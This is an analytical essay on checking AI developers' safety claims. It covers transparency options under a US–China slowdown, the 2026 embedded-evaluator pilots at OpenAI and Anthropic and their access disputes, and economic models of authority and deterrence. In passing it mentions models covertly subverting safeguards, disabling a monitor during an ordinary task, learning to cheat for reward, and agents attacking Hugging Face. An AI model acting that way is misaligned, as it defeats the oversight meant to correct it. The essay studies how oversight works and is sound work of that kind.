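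An AI developer could use the same kind of comparison to show that it runs the model outsiders tested. The comparison would be much less useful for the monitoring claim. To check a new month of agent logs this way, a checker would need another month of logs that everyone accepts as properly monitored and complete, and no checker has one.

### Four ways to run an AI laboratory

The AI 2040 transparency plan considers how much developers should reveal if the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Each government would need to see how the other's developers use their computing power. Model weights would need to stay safe from foreign hackers, and the public would need to keep its access to advanced models. The plan compares four arrangements and, for the first three, roughly estimates what share of algorithmic secrets would leak. Algorithmic secrets are the methods that let a developer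 build better models from the same computing power.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, including code and experiments, but not model weights, much of the training data or a little other sensitive material | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, model weights on their way to the data centres that serve users, and the researchers when they go home | About 47% |
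| Algorithmic security | Model weights only; researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with the outside | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because no such research takes place | Not applicable |

The plan describes these figures as very rough guesses by people who aren't security experts. If they are anywhere near right, censoring reports achieves fairly little and leaks fall sharply only when researchers can't leave, because researchers carry the ideas in their heads.

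The plan favours total research transparency, mainly because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. Officials currently have to get much of their technical advice from employees of the companies they might regulate. If the research were public, academics and competitors could look for mistakes in a developer's safety case. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a system that other people depend on. Developers would also have less reason to race for new methods, since everyone else could copy them immediately. The plan's example is having a model reason in a form people can't read, which might improve its performance but would make it harder to monitor.

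A METR researcher who helped run the *Frontier Risk Report* supports the idea in the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to the risk of misbehaving models. It could ask whether a company used a particular worrying design, but it couldn't ask the company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers, and when the researchers could talk to more people, those people raised many points that METR hadn't considered.

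This is good first-hand evidence that secrecy makes an assessment worse, even when the assessors are honest and the companies cooperate. With total transparency, outsiders could follow up on whatever looked odd. They could also enforce a vague rule, such as a promise not to put too much pressure on a model's chain of thought in training, by looking at what the company did. But the researcher calls the proposal "a very tall order" because it would nearly eliminate some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

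Those drawbacks are a strong objection to one developer, or one country, opening up alone, since its rivals would get the research and give nothing back. An agreement that everyone opens up would partly answer the objection, though the side that is ahead would still give up more. The plan says that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch will probably dislike it. It also acknowledges that developers might avoid safety experiments whose results could embarrass them, much as O'Neill feared that people would soften what they wrote if everyone could read it.

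Secret projects are a harder problem, because anyone running a hidden data centre could use the published methods. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises λ, the chance that cheating succeeds quickly, and in the earlier example doubling λ raised the required detection rate from a third to 88%. Openness makes it much easier to see what happens at declared sites, but technical checks are weakest at finding undeclared ones. The plan's main answer is to limit how fast anyone develops new methods, so that there is less to leak. That could work if the limits held, but the case for openness would then depend on the rest of the agreement.

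Algorithmic security would leave a secret project much less research to build on, but it would also hide most of the research from outsiders. The plan concedes that this means "handing off trust" to the auditors inside, because too little information would get out for outsiders to oversee them properly. American and Chinese auditors would at least have opposed interests, so they would be unlikely to cover up the same violation. But nobody outside could repeat a sample of their work the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

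A ban on large-scale research would need the least access. Governments could declare their chips and let inspectors visit without showing anyone their code. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Inspectors would not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but every country would have had to do without tractors.

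## Who sets the terms of a check: the embedded assessments of 2026

The AI 2040 plan assumes that governments decide how much outsiders may see. In 2026, AI companies made that decision in private negotiations with their evaluators. The companies chose the evaluators, decided which records the evaluators could open and which employees they could question, and would later decide whether to invite them back.

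### Two pledges in September

In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company take in outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his own company to doing so without waiting for the others. He wanted the evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. They would examine the training process as well as the finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

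Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a public authority and a bank can't replace them with others it likes better.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic, also speaking of "employee-like access". This would have been a large change. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests show what a model can do and little about how the company runs it. To investigate the claim that every internal agent run is monitored, an outsider with an employee's access could search the code, read what engineers write to each other, and ask whether any team uses machines that the logging software doesn't reach.

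Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the arrangement in October, Anthropic was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

### Who approves the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". This had not been normal practice. In June, METR (2026) noted in its post evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

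METR and Redwood Research accepted tight limits again when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups had no independent right to disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether or how much OpenAI had cut.

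Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed this. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other.

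Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay. If it applies to Faculty, Anthropic can block a report by the first embedded evaluator it named. OpenAI's position is closer to what it promised, but a right to redact can function much like a right to approve when the finding itself is confidential. For example, if an evaluator discovers that a research team runs unmonitored agents on rented machines, and OpenAI considers those machines' existence confidential, it can remove the finding without changing the evaluator's conclusions. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this sort of overlap between findings and confidential information does lead to arguments and redactions.

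The companies also reasonably feared that evaluators would carry one company's methods to its rivals. Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion. One was to have employees watch the embedded teams, which would protect secrets but make it harder for a worried engineer to speak freely. The other was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. There are few qualified evaluators, so exclusivity would leave each company with fewer to choose from. It would also make each evaluator more dependent on one developer and prevent the same people from comparing two companies' practices.

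Reuters reported that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. The evaluators evidently had some bargaining power, perhaps because both chief executives had made their promises in public and would have looked bad if no credible evaluator had accepted the terms.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While evaluators were negotiating, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to the newsletter thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

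The three researchers said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why they were bargaining at all, given what Altman had already promised, and said nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack. In a post quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

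Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have had good grounds for the dismissals and still have been backing away from the pledge. People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, but Balesni's description of the bargaining fits what Reuters heard from other people. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether the three broke a confidentiality rule.

The dismissals could weaken later assessments even if OpenAI was right. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders, and who isn't sure what is allowed, will probably say less to the next assessor. In September, evaluators had published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that included protection from retaliation among its minimum conditions.

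### The terms of the four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

The assessors negotiated separately and got different terms, some of which remain vague.

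| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly subvert safeguards in training, tests or internal use | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader study of monitoring is planned but not settled | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
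| Who grants further access | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agree the limits; METR sets priorities within them | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Does OpenAI approve the assessor's staff? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Unclear | None, though METR accepts model access and tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |
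| What OpenAI can keep out of the report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Right to report refusals | Yes, including questions it couldn't assess | Can disclose major redactions; otherwise unclear | Yes, including each request and its outcome | Unclear |
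| Route of appeal | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It matters to METR and Apollo because a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat.

The pilots give outsiders far more time than they had before. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days on the assessment between them, compared with the 18 that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent at OpenAI's offices. The assessors also get access that outside testers seldom have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them source code, training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assessment.

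But this is not employee-like access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. She also thought that only two of the four were really allowed to talk to employees. An employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved may still approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

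Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that one team's agents ran unmonitored for a month. Before publishing this, Apollo has to establish it independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI, an official statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible reason, since the engineer could be mistaken and Apollo would then be spreading a rumour. The rule would be a modest restriction if Apollo could look up the machine records itself, but its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the records are outside those limits, OpenAI decides both whether Apollo can see them and whether Apollo can publish without them.

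Amodei said embedded evaluators should mainly check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, but none of the four pilots has that job. thezvi considers this one of the clearest departures from the pledge. METR's proposed second study, on monitoring, would come closest to testing the claim about agent runs, but OpenAI had agreed to it only preliminarily and they hadn't settled its scope.

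### Whom the assessors depend on

METR and Transluce refuse payment, which avoids the most familiar conflict of interest, but both still rely on OpenAI for access and computing power. METR acknowledges its own reliance in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

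Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models' safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a company that could one day sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but most people wouldn't call it an outside check.

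Apollo has a different problem because it has worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That experience makes Apollo better qualified to assess whether the methods work, but it may also make it harder for Apollo to conclude that the earlier joint work missed something. Faculty's ties to Anthropic raise similar questions, particularly whether Faculty's parent company sells services to Anthropic or alongside it.

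Apollo and Transluce reduce these problems by publishing their terms, which lets readers judge for themselves. But neither can remove the most basic problem, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators.

### What evaluators had asked for

Evaluators had set out their demands before OpenAI announced the pilots. The September letter called for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed alignment assessments in which outside experts would run their own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

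METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly and also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI gave it one very large training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches as it learns more. Studying a single run in depth is a defensible way to begin, but it becomes a problem if readers take the result as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general, because OpenAI and METR agreed in advance where METR would look.

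The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document its own conditions in its final report, which should make the pilots easier to compare. If every assessor had to state who approved its staff and who could redact its report, the gaps in the table above would be much harder to leave open. But an assessor could document its terms accurately and still be working under poor ones.

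OpenAI's main defence was that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations. It expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Nobody had settled on a common standard, and starting with a pilot makes sense when neither side has done this before. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than METR had proposed a month earlier. It is also an odd defence of a promise that OpenAI had made in its own words, since OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know that its employees can use Slack.

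Security and confidentiality are better reasons to limit access. Internal messages mix safety discussions with trade secrets, personal matters and legal advice, so a company could reasonably hesitate to show all of them to six outsiders. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for timely safety claims.

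The July exercise suggests that security alone can't justify a narrow scope. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. Those precautions limit what information evaluators can take with them, whatever they are studying. But evaluators can still remember ideas, so a developer could have good reason to withhold its most valuable methods.

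Managed access offers a compromise between these positions. Under this arrangement, the host of an arms inspection hides irrelevant secrets but helps the inspectors answer their question by other means. If OpenAI won't open its Slack to Apollo, it could let Apollo choose the search terms and have a lawyer whom both sides accept remove unrelated material. OpenAI's promise not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable is valuable, but it would be stronger if OpenAI also had to offer a substitute whenever it refused a request.

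### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence OpenAI's decisions while the two sides were still talking.

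According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. This doesn't refute Meinke, because a reinforcement learning run is one part of one model's training, however much computing power it uses.

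Whether that part is enough depends on which claim Apollo is testing. OpenAI had announced four, which Apollo would assess in two stages:

- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards;
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

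One large run could provide good evidence on the first claim, at least for that model. It would provide very little on the third, because checking that claim requires records of what OpenAI's employees used models for. A model might behave well throughout training and then disable a monitor when a researcher gives it an ordinary programming task.

The most charitable reading is that Chen meant only the first stage. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on tests, internal use and detectability, so OpenAI might open the other records later. Even on that reading, if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had publicly offered, whether or not the offer met Altman's pledge. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had announced access to more than one selected model, to monitoring systems and to behaviours those systems had flagged.

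Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo, arguing that Apollo didn't have enough access to assess the claims it was supposed to assess and would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be better than a reassuring report based on too little evidence, but it would still leave the public without an answer after four months' work.

Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement was about refusals and how much was about access OpenAI hadn't yet decided on. Delay could matter almost as much as refusal in a fixed-length pilot. The Hugging Face investigators got their fullest evidence only for their last visit.

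### The same measures for both companies

OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, though it intends to continue at least with Transluce. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which had earlier been choosing an evaluator, had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI claims a right to redact, while Anthropic offers evaluators it knows full control over what they publish but wants to approve reports by new ones. An evaluator new to both companies would have more freedom at OpenAI, at least on the terms the two described to Reuters.

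In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says neither company is providing the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. OpenAI's shortfalls are easy to document because Transluce and Apollo published so much about their terms, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic's evaluators have better terms.

In his November essay, Amodei also asked for laws requiring embedded evaluators, who would verify safety controls. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that he would give the power to block a dangerous model to separate auditors, either government agencies or authorised third parties. He evidently thinks evaluators can have an employee's view of a company without a right to run it.

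OpenAI's pilots support him on this. METR can study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce can read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, but the published terms give neither a right to stop a run or delay a release. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the control assumption. The developer has most of the power, because it decides what the assessors see during the pilot and whether there will be another one. An assessor who presses too hard therefore risks losing access.

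### Can a right to report refusals repair the check?

Apollo and Transluce both secured a partial remedy. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its version "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal.

The right to mention a refusal prevents one serious kind of false reassurance. Suppose an assessor asks for the billing records of every cloud company that OpenAI rents machines from, and OpenAI refuses. If the assessor couldn't mention this, it might have to write that it found no unmonitored runs in the records it reviewed, which readers could easily take as good news. The right lets the assessor add that it never saw the records most likely to show such runs.

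This also improves on the Frontier Risk Report, whose participants could leave without anyone announcing it. If a refusal is visible, sceptical readers can suspect bad news, as Milgrom's buyer did. How strongly they should suspect it depends on how often a developer with nothing to hide would refuse.

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a developer's records would reveal a serious problem. Suppose also that developers with such a problem refuse 90% of requests to see their records. If developers without one refuse only 30%, a refusal should raise the readers' estimate from 20% to 43%. If they refuse 80%, because they regard nearly everything as a trade secret, the estimate should rise only to 22%. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal by a developer that routinely cites intellectual property, which gives developers a reason to refuse routinely.

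An outside judge could make refusals informative again by examining the withheld material and checking whether the stated reason is genuine. Transluce has something like this, since it can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce says the committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, and it can probably settle many disputes. But it belongs to the organisation under assessment, so it offers limited reassurance to a reader who distrusts OpenAI as a whole.

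The right to report refusals doesn't help with information that the contract excludes from the start. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. Because readers know this in advance and the rule applies whether the results are good or bad, they can't infer anything from Transluce's silence about the model. Unlike case-by-case redaction, the rule doesn't let OpenAI hide only the embarrassing results. But the public learns nothing about models that may be more capable than anything on sale and that run as agents inside the company.

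The right also does not protect an assessor who wants to come back. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and the details of that assessment are still undecided. An assessor in this position might not request something it expects OpenAI to refuse, and the list of refusals would not include a request it never made. The worry is realistic, since a similar one influenced how METR and Redwood drafted their Hugging Face report.

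A standard list of requests would help. If every assessor had to ask for the same basic records and publish the answers, OpenAI couldn't treat a question about rented machines as a sign of hostility from Apollo, and Apollo couldn't quietly leave the question out. The developer could still refuse the requests or decline to invite an assessor. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the assessor and guarantee its access for a fixed period.

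## How knowing about a developer can turn into power over it

An assessor that the developer could neither choose nor dismiss would still have no right to stop a training run or delay a release. Defenders of the control assumption can answer that it wouldn't need one. It could advise a regulator who does have that right, or report violations to people who punish them. The developer's staff might even rearrange their work to please the assessor before it had found anything. (It could also exploit the secrets it sees, but that would be an abuse of the check.)

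### Advising the people who decide

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

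The two economists explain this with a model of a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and each can put effort into finding out. At least one project would be very bad for the superior, so if she has learned nothing, she would rather do nothing than choose at random. If she learns the facts, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because on average it is better for her than no project.

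If the superior understands the projects with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate makes the decision with probability (1 − E) × e.

Suppose a regulator can block the release of a new AI model but understands the issue only 20% of the time. An evaluator with no legal powers understands it 80% of the time, and the regulator follows the evaluator's advice whenever it doesn't understand the issue. If neither party's understanding depends on the other's, the evaluator decides 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of releases.

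| Who understands the issue | Share of releases | What settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, with or without the evaluator | 20% | The regulator's own judgement |
| Only the evaluator | 64% | The evaluator's advice |
| Neither | 16% | Whatever the law prescribes when the regulator does nothing |

The evaluator's understanding alone lets it settle more than three times as many releases as the regulator. Its share would grow if the regulator were overworked or in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A regulator that receives a 300-page evaluation two days before a launch is in a similar position.

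But in those cases, the regulator would often have made the same decision if it had understood the issue. If the two would agree 90% of the time, only 6.4% of releases involve a decision that the evaluator brought about and an informed regulator would have rejected. If they would agree half the time, the figure is 32%.

A sensible regulator might stop listening well before then. In the basic model, the superior follows even a rather selfish subordinate because his favourite project will, at worst, bring her no profit. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that this changes if the subordinate might recommend something harmful. She can then refuse to act until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

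The evaluator could lose its influence even if the regulator thinks it is usually right. Suppose the regulator gains 1 by following good advice, loses 4 by following bad advice, and gets 0 by ignoring the evaluator. It should follow the advice only if it expects more than 80% of it to be good. If the regulator thinks the evaluator is right 75% of the time, the evaluator would not decide any releases, however much it knew, unless it could produce evidence that the regulator could check.

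The evaluator's share also falls to zero if nobody in its audience can act. If it reports only to journalists and academics, it may understand 80% of releases and settle none through advice. The embedded assessors of 2026 were close to this position, although one, Transluce, gives its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that committee can hold back a release and trusts Transluce more than it trusts OpenAI's managers, Transluce has some real authority in the company.

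Someone may also have the right to act but not use it, because acting would do too much harm. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets a subordinate go ahead with a project and can stop it later, but stopping it hurts her too. She overrules him only when his choice would hurt her more. If hospitals already depend on a model, a regulator might refuse to withdraw it over a modest fault, even if the regulator believed everything the evaluator said.

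### Whose power the evaluator takes

In this example, the 64% comes mostly from the developer. Before the evaluator arrived, the regulator understood 20% of releases itself and relied for the rest on the developer, which understood its own model 90% of the time. The developer therefore settled 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of releases. The AI 2040 transparency plan criticizes roughly this dependence on company advice.

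Now suppose the regulator prefers the evaluator's advice and asks the developer only when the evaluator has none. The developer then settles 0.16 × 0.9, or about 14%, of releases. The regulator settles 20%, as before.

A developer in this position would have less control because of outside evaluation, but nobody had given it a right to decide those releases. It had decided them because the regulator knew too little to disagree, and the evaluator ended that by offering a second opinion. The regulator could depend less on both of them by hiring its own experts. If it came to understand 60% of releases, the evaluator's share would fall from 64% to 32%. The evaluator would also have less reason to investigate, because its work would matter half as often.

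The developer can respond by saying less. In one version of the model, the subordinate starts with private information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. He shares it only if the fraction of his preferred benefit that he would get from her informed choice is greater than his own chance of understanding the projects, so he keeps it to himself when his interests are far enough from hers.

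Suppose a developer understands its model 80% of the time and expects an informed regulator's decision to give it, on average, half of what it wants. It stays silent because 0.5 is less than 0.8. It would talk if it expected to get 90% of what it wants. A developer that keeps the right to decide doesn't have this reason to stay silent, because a well-informed outsider can only make suggestions.

This suggests that an evaluator without powers may learn more than one with them. The advantage shrinks if the evaluator passes everything to a regulator, since the developer will then be as careful with the evaluator as with the regulator. The result also assumes that nobody can compel the subordinate to share what he knows. A legal duty to hand over records would weaken the result, at least for records that an outsider knows to ask for.

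### Making a violation expensive

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows in advance which project is best, and closer supervision can discourage a subordinate from looking for it. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with theories of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those theories, closer checking makes people behave better.

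The claim that a developer monitors every internal agent run fits the second kind of theory fairly well. An unmonitored run breaks the promise, and both sides know it. A developer that thinks only about money will keep the promise if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the developer gains by cheating.

Suppose a developer would save $1 million by leaving some of its runs unmonitored. If it skips 1% of runs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an unmonitored one, so a penalty of about $1.1 million is enough to deter it. If it can save the same amount by skipping only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 26% and the penalty has to be about $3.9 million. In this calculation, a developer that faces no penalty still gains from skipping runs even if it is certain to be caught.

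The checker determines the probability that a violation is detected (p), but somebody else usually imposes the penalty (F). In Gujarat, more honest audits cut pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties.

Someone who holds the control assumption could reply that large penalties often exist before the checker arrives. If the penalty for a violation is $100 million, a checker who raises the chance of detection from 1% to 50% adds $49 million to the expected cost of cheating. Few developers would ignore that, and they would hardly care that someone other than the checker collects the fine.

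That is a lot of influence, but so far it only makes the developer do what a rule or its own promise already requires. Whoever wrote the rule decided what the developer should do. The checker can't use the fine for unmonitored runs to choose which models the developer trains, just as a tax inspector can't use the penalties for evasion to choose what a shop sells.

The checker gains more power when it has discretion. It may decide which teams to examine and how closely, so it could be strict with one company and easy on another. If a rule requires "adequate" monitoring, the checker's opinion of what is adequate becomes the rule in practice. If a penalty follows automatically from the checker's report, the checker can punish a developer that has done nothing wrong.

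Better evidence limits some of this power. A regulator that insists on seeing the committed logs doesn't have to take the checker's word that a run was unmonitored, and a second checker can look at the same logs. Cryptographic checks can therefore reduce the personal power of whoever carries them out, even though they seem to give outsiders more power over a developer. These checks do less to stop the checker from picking its targets unfairly, unless it has to pick them at random.

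### Working for the inspector

Advice and deterrence both need an audience that can act. A checker might also gain power in a third way, which requires only that people expect somebody to look at their work.

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how auditing spread far beyond company accounts in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Hospitals, universities and public services had medical, teaching and value-for-money audits. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), traces the growth to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE, auditing was historically a neutral process of gathering and presenting evidence, but it grew into a way of governing organisations.

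Power thought that organisations adapt to audits by making themselves easy to audit, and that this can go wrong in opposite ways. They may keep records that satisfy the auditor but have little to do with their real work, which he called decoupling. Or the auditor's idea of good work may come to determine how they work, which he called colonisation. The employers O'Neill describes, who write bland references because somebody might publish them, are an example of decoupling, and the charities that cut staff to improve their ratings are an example of colonisation.

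An audit gives the checker much power over what an organisation does only through colonisation, where the organisation reshapes its work around the audit. A decoupled developer shows the auditor tidy logs and carries on as before, which escapes control but also defeats the purpose of the check.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics of *The Audit Society* with a model in which an audit trail helps shape the organisation that keeps it. A developer's logs could easily have this effect. If an auditor looks for a verdict at the end of every log, engineers will write software that always produces one. They might then split long agent tasks into short ones that the monitor handles well, and avoid experiments whose logs would be hard to explain, even though the auditor asked for neither change. The developer's security team and managers would also have their own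 uses for a record of what everyone is doing. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), Power sees the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blurring more generally.

Nguyen argues that none of this requires a formal system of punishment. He distinguishes transparency, which makes information available for other people's decisions, from accountability, which involves formal sanctions for failure. He thinks constant scrutiny is intrusive even without sanctions.

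Besides expert reasons that the public can't follow, he worries about what he calls intimate reasons, which people understand only because they share a certain experience. His examples include living under oppression and belonging to an artistic community, but technical teams may have something similar. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense that one is going wrong before she can say why. If she has to justify every interruption to an auditor, she may let the run continue until she has a reason she can write down.

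This is the most far-reaching argument for the control assumption, because anticipation can affect decisions that no rule mentions. It may explain why some companies resist even an assessor with no powers. But there may be nobody directing this influence. Charity Navigator had no right to tell a charity how many people to employ. Its ratings may still have determined how much a charity spent on overheads if donors followed them closely, because a charity that refused to cut overheads could have lost the money it needed to operate. Other charities could ignore the ratings. Some cuts also harmed charities' work, which Charity Navigator presumably did not want.

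A checker that makes engineers more cautious without intending to or noticing has changed the developer but hasn't controlled it. The checker would come closer to control if it understood how people reacted and adjusted its questions to steer them. For example, an assessor who wanted a team to drop a research method could ask about it at every visit until the team gave it up.

### How people react to being controlled

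Experiments suggest that steering people in this way is harder than it looks. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired people, with one acting as boss and the other as worker. The worker chose an effort level of up to 120. More effort cost the worker money and benefited the boss. Before the worker chose, the boss could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the version of the experiment.

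Most workers did less when the boss imposed a minimum. Workers who cared only about money would always have done the least allowed, so a minimum would have made them do more. Bosses who set no minimum earned more in all three versions, although with the minimum of 20 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most workers who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

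Later experiments support only part of this. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden costs of control* (2012) and largely confirmed that some people do less when controlled. But the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the boss. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed on its page *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

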